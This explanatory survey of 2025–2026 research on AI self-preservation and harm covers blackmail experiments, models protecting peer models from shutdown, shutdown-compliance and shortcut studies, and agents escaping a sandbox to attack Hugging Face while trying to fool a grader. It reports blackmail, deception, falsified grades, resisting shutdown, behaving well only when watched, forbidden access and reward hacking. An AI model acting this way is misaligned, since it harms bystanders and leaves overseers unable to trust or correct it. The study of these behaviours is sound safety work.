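Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would harm someone to stay in service. In the main experiment, 16 models from several companies each played Alex, an agent that handled email for a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to replace Alex later that day and was having an affair. The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it tried to stop the replacement by threatening to reveal the affair.

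The researchers didn't tell the models to use blackmail, but they wrote the story so that nothing else seemed likely to work. Other emails implied that a colleague had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody with the power to overrule him could be reached. The models also had the goal of serving American interests, which the company was abandoning for a more global outlook that the replacement would share.

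In a second version, the models had no assigned goal, and the emails said the replacement shared Alex's priorities but performed better. This is close to the experiment suggested earlier to test whether a model protects itself only for the sake of a goal.

| Model | Blackmail with a goal at stake | Blackmail with no goal at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
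| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped when the replacement no longer threatened a goal, as the coffee-fetching argument predicts. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 mostly carried on, so an assigned goal can't fully explain their behavior. In some runs, the model wrote statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". In others, it argued that it had been good for the company, or that nobody could verify the claim about the replacement's priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup.

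Models also did harm when their survival was not in question. In another experiment, the company was moving away from the model's goal but guaranteed that nobody would replace or restrict the model. A supposed rival that shared the goal asked for confidential documents. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run in the espionage experiment ended in a leak.

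In the most extreme experiment, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Anthropic excluded models that seemed to misunderstand the situation. Of the ten that remained, nine cancelled the call in at least some runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%. Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived, but of all these experiments it comes closest to the extinction argument's case of a machine that lets a person die because that person is in its way.

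Unclear instructions explain less here than they did in the maths test. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%. However, Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier results of this kind largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared without that emphasis. This agrees with GPT-4.1's results but not with Claude Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate when it had no assigned goal.

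Another possible explanation is that the models knew they were in a test and played along with the story. Anthropic examined this by asking Claude Opus 4, in 500 trials, to consider whether the situation was a test or real before it acted.

| What Claude Opus 4 said about the situation | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| It was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was a test | 64.8% | 6.5% |

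In the remaining runs, the model did not say whether it was in a test. It blackmailed much less often when it said that it was in a test, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been performing for its examiners. Anthropic concludes that its tests may understate how badly models would behave in a realistic setting.

That conclusion is uncertain because the researchers did not control which runs the model treated as real. Something else, such as how absorbed the model became in the scenario, could have led it both to call the situation real and to blackmail Kyle. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Still, the figures suggest that a model can behave better when it suspects a test, which makes any good test result harder to trust.

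The rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the story to make two of the company's own models more likely to misbehave. They acknowledge that placing the affair next to the shutdown may have made blackmail look like the expected response. When they published the study, they had seen no such behaviour in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team explaining that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". This helps explain why the story includes an affair and a deadline, but not the 86%, since the models could have declined to blackmail anyone.

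### What retraining changed

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation for the blackmail. The short version, quoted in The Next Web (2026), attributes the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer version, puts as much weight on a gap in Anthropic's own training. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools to act with, so it had little safety training to draw on when it was given an inbox and faced a threat. It treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does.

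The researchers had considered two other explanations: that their safety training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, or that the habit had spread from training on other skills. In either case, further reinforcement learning would be expected to make the problem worse. But when they tracked several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm, its behaviour improved. This is evidence against the first explanation, but weaker evidence against the second, because the training did not include the tasks that might have taught the habit.

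Two further results support the idea that the model was imitating a character. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the facts were otherwise the same. The different name seems to have made the model act less like the character it had learned in safety training. The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well, and it then misbehaved significantly less in their tests, although none of the stories was written to deal with blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

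The stories helped even without those documents, though they illustrated the same principles. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. A far smaller collection of conversations, in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well, even though the AI in them faces no threat and has nothing to sabotage.

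The advice probably matters because a model can pass a familiar test without learning anything more general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Thornley raised this worry about an AI that learns not to block its shutdown button and then finds another way to stay on. The researchers could see the difference here because they had other tests to compare.

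Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail test and its companion tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not treat this as proof of safety, because their tests may miss some situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four other kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Still, retraining on good stories and a few conversations can largely remove the tendency to blackmail, so it looks more like a learned role than something any intelligent agent must arrive at. The same retraining might work less well on a model that had concluded from a goal of its own that it should preserve itself.

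### Protecting other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, would disable another model's off switch. A model that did this couldn't be trying to save itself, at least not directly. In their scenarios, a model works for a fictional AI company and has to grade another model's work or tidy up files on a server. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. The first model learns from company files or a memory summary how well the two have worked together. Its instructions don't include protecting any model.

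All eight models protected another model from shutdown at least sometimes. Some inflated the other model's marks to keep it above the threshold for shutdown, and some changed the settings that controlled the shutdown. Others copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. Some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. The rates were lower, but not zero, for partners with a record of being uncooperative.

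Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the job openly, calling it unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. This is less dangerous than falsifying a grade, because people can see the refusal and overrule it or give the work to someone else.

Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had information about a partner, compared with 1% when it did not. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its partner would lose a companion if it were shut down.

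These results don't fit well with the theory that models protect themselves only as a means to completing a task. Preserving the other model didn't help with the assigned task, and usually required doing it badly. The prompts also didn't stress the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation for the earlier experiments doesn't apply to these results.

Critics question the term "peer-preservation" more than the study's results. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who was not surprised by the results, because the models learned from text written by people, and people protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study treats models too much like people, and that it is safer to say they are "just doing weird things". Other critics suspect that the models recognised that the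 situation was artificial. Potter replied that the term describes an outcome and does not claim that models have a motive to protect each other. However, Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers speculating that the motive could be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

A replication posted on LessWrong, *Peer-preservation in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of partner. The models again protected their partners, and did so more when the past relationship was good. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the published ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran that model, perhaps because Google had changed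 it in the meantime.

The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across the four models tested this way, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. This result is hard to explain as solidarity among machines, but it fits Dickerson's explanation and the idea of a general aversion to harming others, which safety training may have extended to any colleague in trouble. If that aversion is the cause, the behavior is almost the opposite of the indifference in the paperclip story, although it still leads a model to deceive the people it works for.

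Training may also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of training. The combined rate for the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%. But copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A test that measured only weight copying would have shown a large improvement. The result may not be typical, because it comes from a single small model and Kutasov and colleagues found improvements in Claude across a wider range of tests.

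The practical danger is the same whatever the motive. Companies increasingly use one AI system to check the work of another, and Dawn Song, who led the original study, points out that this fails if the checker hides the misbehavior of the system it is checking. Song recommends monitoring what models write while they reason. In the replication, this would have exposed Kimi K2.5 in 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, because it wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification for doing so.

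## How often do models protect themselves in ordinary work, and for what reason?

When somebody interrupts ordinary coding work and asks an AI agent to stop, most leading models stop nearly every time. Agents protect themselves much more often, in about a quarter of cases across 15 models, when a user lets them make a decision about their own future. Some of this behaviour protects the agent itself, and some protects its task or the people who depend on it.

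### Why rates from provoked tests don't carry over

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), report in *Propensity Inference* that the first versions of their tests typically produced no misbehaviour. They had to change the tests until some appeared, so the resulting rates, like those from Anthropic's blackmail story, don't measure how often users would encounter the behaviour.

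Searching for misbehaviour can also mislead researchers about its cause. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time, whether or not it is threatened with deletion. If researchers write 20 versions of a test that includes the threat and run each version 20 times, there is a 79% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more runs, a rate of at least 15%. If they pick that version, remove the threat and run it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions.

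Unclear instructions can also lead to behavior that looks like self-preservation. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya re-examined a test in which a model reads in a file that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, developers will not deploy it and will instead put it through "unlearning", training that removes abilities. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers removed that sentence and moved the consequences to a change log at the bottom of a longer file, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3. They conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores, but their changes also made the threat less prominent,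 which may account for part of the fall.

A model may also recognise that a scenario is a test. The measured rate of self-protection is then too low if the model behaves better because it is being tested, and too high if it acts out the story the scenario suggests.

### Interrupting real coding work

Researchers can avoid a staged scene by starting from work that nobody designed as a safety test. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of programming tasks, inserted a request to stop partway through, and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. The recordings came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from developers' real sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

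Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave was that the request looked suspicious. In other cases, models put the task first or said they had nearly finished. When a message told Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, it replied that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

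Doubt about who sent a request to stop is a legitimate reason to keep working, because an attacker could hide a false stop command in a file. Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from zero to 23.0%. But when the researchers planted false commands in data, Fable 5 wrongly stopped only once in 32 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 26 times. Doubt also doesn't explain every failure to comply, since 60.8% of those in the developers' sessions came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

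The tests built from developers' sessions are also fairly hard to recognise as tests. Two AI judges rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. With the stop request included, these tests averaged 0.79, about the same as transcripts of genuine use (0.81). The tests built from benchmarks were much more obvious, scoring about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench.

### When breaking a rule helps with the task

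A stop request tests only whether an agent obeys. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents take forbidden shortcuts that would help them finish a job. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before its computer closes down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program checked the state of the files and services to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the score did not depend on what the agent said about its motives.

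Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of the cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their combined runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it.

Every task came in eight versions, with 210 runs of each. The differences between them help to explain why agents took the shortcut.

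| Version of the tasks | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 1.9% |
| Baseline, but somebody is watching | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the rule is vague | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, and the agent faces permanent termination | 1.4% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
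| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route is blocked | 17.6% |

Permission raised the rate at which agents took the shortcut by 6.2 percentage points, measured by comparing the baseline with the version that permits a helpful shortcut, since the shortcut is equally useful in both. The two versions that permit the shortcut have the same rules, so comparing them shows the effect of usefulness. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, as one would expect if they treated it as a means to finishing the task. If they had simply liked having other people's credits or extra access, they should have taken them in both versions.

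The headline figure includes 86 cases, but 18 of them came from the two permitted versions and broke no rule. Without those versions, there were 68 shortcuts in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate at which agents took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. In one pair of runs, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 were each 500 credits short after trying the permitted remedies. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and reported that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Even with the official route blocked, agents avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of runs, and telling them that success was critical made no difference. They seem to have responded more to whether the shortcut was necessary than to how important they were told the task was.

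Giving an agent an acceptable way to fail can reduce shortcuts. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report problems reduced this to four runs, as did a tool for recording that the task could not be completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more than Gemini 3 Flash, which still took the shortcut in three or four of its nine runs in each condition.

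### Decisions about the agent itself

Few of those seven tasks put the agent's own future at stake, but all 142 scenarios in *SurvAIval* do something similar. In a typical one, an agent that checks drug doses for a hospital discovers that its checks have been faulty. Reporting this will get it deactivated, and a simulated human leaves the decision to the agent. AI judges then rate whether the agent resisted, and a fixed set of rules checks its tool use to see whether it took the necessary step.

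Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the agent never took the step the human needed. In 35% of cases, agents promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% they falsely claimed to have taken it.

Models with similar rates can behave very differently. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate was 61%, nearly as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. The researchers count this as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, though many people would be glad if an agent asked again before deciding its own fate. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its cases and interfered directly with the mechanism that would remove it in 46%.

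Agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of runs, the highest rate among the nine types of decision. Resistance to shutdown, which earlier researchers studied most, ranked near the middle. This is relevant to the theory of instrumental convergence, which covers resources as well as survival. But each type of decision had only about five of the 46 basic scenarios, so the exact ranking could depend on how the researchers wrote a few of them.

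To find out what makes agents resist, the researchers took 12 of the basic scenarios and changed one pressure at a time. Self-preservation blocked the necessary step in 24% of runs when the agent faced permanent deletion, but in only 12% when it faced a restricted mode that preserved its settings and data. No other change had as large an effect. Telling agents that an outside reviewer would see everything they did had no significant effect.

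### Why 5.1% and 26.4% don't conflict

The *Instrumental Choices* percentage covers only a particular shortcut, such as an unapproved transfer, while the *SurvAIval* percentage also covers milder resistance, such as stalling or arguing before complying. Direct interference, which most resembles a forbidden shortcut, occurred in 19% of *SurvAIval*'s cases of self-preservation, or about 5% of all its runs. This is close to 5.1% only by coincidence, since the models and tasks were different, but the comparison shows how much the rate depends on the definition.

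The situations also differ. Every basic scenario in *SurvAIval* combines eight pressures towards self-preservation, including permanent deletion, no review of the agent's actions and a poor fallback if the agent is removed. The other scenarios relax only one of these pressures. In *Instrumental Choices*, the official route works in seven of the eight versions, so the agent can usually finish its task without breaking a rule.

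Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in all three studies, which allows a comparison without changing the model.

| Test | What counts | Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SurvAIval* | Any resistance to a decision about itself | 64% |
| *Instrumental Choices* | Taking the shortcut | 16.7% |
| *ShutdownMod*, Terminal-Bench | Failing to stop when asked | 1.1% |
| *ShutdownMod*, developers' sessions | Failing to stop when asked | 0% |

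How often a model protects itself in ordinary use also depends on how often users put agents in each situation, which these figures don't measure. If one session in a thousand included a decision like those in *SurvAIval*, and agents resisted 26.4% of the time, they would resist in about one session in 3,800. That would be rare for any one user, but a service with a million sessions would have more than 260 cases a day.

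### The agent or its task?

The best evidence on what agents are protecting comes from the reasons they gave in *SurvAIval* and how those reasons changed with the situation. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of cases of self-preservation, their task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons alone are weak evidence, because a model may give whatever reason sounds acceptable. But the cases where agents cited their own fate and the cases where they cited their task were affected by different changes in the situation.

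In the 12 scenarios that the researchers varied, agents resisted and cited their own fate in 10% of runs, and resisted and cited the task in 12%. Replacing deletion with restriction cut resistance that cited the agent's fate to 3% of runs, but didn't change resistance that cited the task. Assuring the agent that the work would get done without it halved resistance that cited the task, but didn't change resistance that cited the agent's fate.

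Giving the agents that assurance resembles the experiment proposed earlier for telling a goal from a habit of finishing tasks. The drop by half suggests that some agents responded to whether the result was safe, as an agent with a goal would. The remaining cases could come from habit or from agents that did not believe the assurance.

The researchers also wrote pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who would bear the cost.

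| Decision | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts used to train a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Take a knowledge test | 24% if a high score means deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
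| List services to keep after a budget cut | 64% if the cut removes an ordinary tool | 51% if it removes the agent |

The transcripts are good evidence that some agents protect themselves in particular, because the work is the same whoever the detector will monitor. The knowledge test also suggests this, but it is weaker evidence. It closely resembles the arithmetic test in which DeepSeek R1 concluded that its user wanted a low score, and some of these agents may have made the same inference.

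The other two pairs are evidence against a general survival drive. Agents were far more willing to delete themselves when no clinic would lose its notes. Keeping the memory to save the notes was still disobedient, because they could have told the human about the notes instead, but it was closer to excessive helpfulness than to selfishness. In the budget-cut scenario, agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. The 13-point difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that they preferred the tool.

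Other studies disagree about how much a threat to the agent matters. In *Instrumental Choices*, warning agents of permanent termination did not increase shortcuts, perhaps because most of the shortcuts would have rescued a budget or a job, not the agent. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman and colleagues (2026) looked for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that nobody had assigned. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Hopman's team found low rates in realistic settings, but that prompt text encouraging the agent to act on its own initiative could change those rates greatly. With one such prompt, according to *SurvAIval*, removing a threat of deletion nearly eliminated scheming by Gemini 3 Pro. Telling an agent that the user would later read its spreadsheet raised scheming by up to 25 percentage points for one model and prompt, whereas an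 agent afraid of being caught would be expected to scheme less. Hopman's rates are not comparable with the 5.1%, since a shortcut taken openly for an assigned task would not count as scheming.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* summarises *Propensity Inference*, which covered 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation. The six that affected what an agent could gain by misbehaving explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour, and the other six, which included instructions to avoid misbehaviour or consult people, explained the rest. This split depends partly on which features the researchers chose. Having an assigned goal and having a goal that conflicted with people's each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. A threat to replace or restrict the agent was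 not among the four most influential features, so on average these models responded more to a conflict over goals than to danger to themselves.

### Loyalty to an assigned role

An agent can also seem to protect itself because it is arguing for the side it was given. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias with 1,000 pairs of questions. They told a model that it was a company's current AI system and that a candidate to replace it had slightly better test scores, then asked whether the company should switch. They also asked the same model to answer as the candidate, with the same scores. A pair counts as self-preservation only if the model recommends keeping the current system when it is that system and replacing it when it is the candidate.

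Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of pairs, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Models playing the current system often invented drawbacks to switching, then dismissed such drawbacks when playing the candidate. Migliarini and colleagues also asked some models to judge as outsiders. Those judgements mostly agreed with the candidate's, so in the most biased models the current system's judgements were the skewed ones. A reasonable preference for keeping what already works therefore can't fully explain the result.

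But each role was a few lines of text, and the models may have been finding reasons for a position they were told to defend, as a debater would. One Qwen model's rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the researchers changed the text to describe the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, and to 32.1% when they told the model to accept replacement. This is consistent with models acting out the character they are given, though the first drop could also mean that they care less about being replaced by something similar to themselves.

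A model that rarely protects itself can still show poor judgement. In a further test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with worse reported scores. An operator who followed its advice could end up with a weaker system. The test measures only recommendations, and a model that recommends keeping itself might still shut down when told to.

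### What remains hidden

Reading an agent's private reasoning can only partly check the reasons it gives. In *SurvAIval*, the open model gpt-oss-120b resisted in 79 of the runs with saved reasoning. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of them, but it told the human so in only 17 of those 35. Counts of stated reasons may therefore understate how often agents protect themselves. The private reasoning may also omit the actual cause of the behaviour, and a model imitating a frightened character would write about survival too.

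Recognising a test doesn't reliably stop models from protecting themselves. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B wrote that the situation was probably a test in at least 95% of the runs with saved reasoning, yet they showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them, respectively. The researchers infer that test awareness is unlikely to be the main cause. That is a reasonable inference, but a model that thinks it is probably in a test may behave differently from one that believes a deletion is real.

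The simulated human in *SurvAIval* also stays silent after handing over the decision. A real operator who noticed a delay would repeat the request, and some agents might then comply. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test could also miss self-protection, because an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would pass perfectly. Their models were pursuing newly assigned tasks, and a model with a harmful goal acquired in training might resist more. They suggest deliberately training such models to find out.

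## Have AI agents taken resources or harmed bystanders while doing assigned tasks?

AI agents have taken resources or harmed bystanders in experiments, during training, and in tests that reached other companies' systems. Nobody told the agents in the five cases below to harm the people and machines they harmed. The assigned work was harmless in the first three cases. The last two, which did the most damage to outsiders, happened in tests of hacking ability with safeguards switched off. They are less direct examples of a harmless goal going wrong because hacking is not a harmless task.

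### Agents that got in one another's way

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program, on a shared server, in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one copy could succeed.

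All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 later admitted that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

Anthropic ran 120 trials of up to four hours with each model. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their trials. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or never settled. In many of the truces across the models, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

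The 98% is less reassuring than it looks because it includes some trials in which one copy of Mythos 5 had already won by force and then gave the others their access back. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often lock out their rivals before making peace, and can lock them out faster than weaker models can. If the other party had been a person with work on the server, the damage would have been done before the model restored their access.

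This is a small-scale example of how harmless goals can lead to conflict. The agents were assigned to rewrite a program, and they acted against one another only because their plans needed the same server. But the researchers gave them instructions that could not all be carried out, and the only harm was to other agents and a test machine. The percentages measure how models handle conflicting instructions, not how often users give them.

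Agents can also use up a shared resource without fighting over it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, but they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and together they made the system nearly useless to everyone. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

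Anthropic's explanation is that copies of one model tend to act alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. If one copy floods a queue, the rest probably will too. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will run on different models and have different histories, so the danger may be smaller than the queue result suggests.

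AI agents in a simulated market coordinated their prices, likely at customers' expense. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The instruction to make a profit was ordinary, but it gave the agents no reason to consider what buyers paid.

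### A mail server destroyed to keep a secret

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers looked for weaknesses in AI agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own mail server. The owner lost a working mail system, and the message remained on the email provider's computers.

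The agent was trying to protect a confidence, which is a respectable aim, but it gave that aim far too much weight and misunderstood where the message was stored. The case resembles the robot that knocks over the vase, because nobody had told the agent that the mail server mattered. It is a poor example of an agent gathering resources or protecting itself, because the agent destroyed one of its own most useful tools. Doing so did not even serve its goal, so bad judgement explains the action better than good planning.

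The evidence is a single episode. Shapira and colleagues chose eleven case studies to illustrate what can go wrong, and many of the researchers were trying to cause trouble. The episode shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, a model that a team at Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks with software tools. During training, a firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but then found from their training records that the alarms coincided with times when the model was running code.

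The mining took processors away from training, raised the team's bills and exposed Alibaba to legal trouble. Nobody had prompted the agent to mine, and the paper calls the behaviour one of the "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while training it with rewards for results.

That phrase suggests that the agent mined because money or computing power, both commonly listed as convergent means, would help it with its task. But mining uses up computing power, so an agent that needed more of it for its work would have had little reason to divert the processors it already had. Money is useful only to an agent that can spend it, and the paper does not describe the agent spending the proceeds, planning to spend them, or doing better at any task because of them.

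Other explanations do not require the agent to have had a plan. Reinforcement learning makes a model try many actions, and this model's training data probably included many accounts of hijacked servers, which intruders often use for mining. The model may have imitated those accounts. If mining earned no reward, training would not have reinforced it, and it would be expected to occur occasionally and without a pattern. This is consistent with the team's finding that the alarms recurred irregularly. The agent might also have run software that contained a hidden mining program. The alarms would then still have coincided with the agent's actions, even though it had not chosen to mine.

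It would be easier to decide between these explanations with the agent's written reasoning, a record of where the money went, and data on whether the agent mined more often when mining could help with its task. The paper includes none of these, nor the amount of computing power lost. It is good evidence that an agent in training can cause expensive, unauthorised use of computers, but calling the behaviour "instrumental" is still a guess about why it happened.

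### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

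The agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and other outside parties. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also disabled one of OpenAI's internal services and later gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that they used an application and an account belonging to customers of two other companies as bases for the attack.

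OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had set up a shared message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls expecting a few separate escapes, or one agent and its helpers.

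The attack was part of an attempt to cheat. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents spent days attacking another company for information that could not have improved their scores.

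One of the four causes OpenAI names is reward hacking, which training had sometimes encouraged. For example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model.

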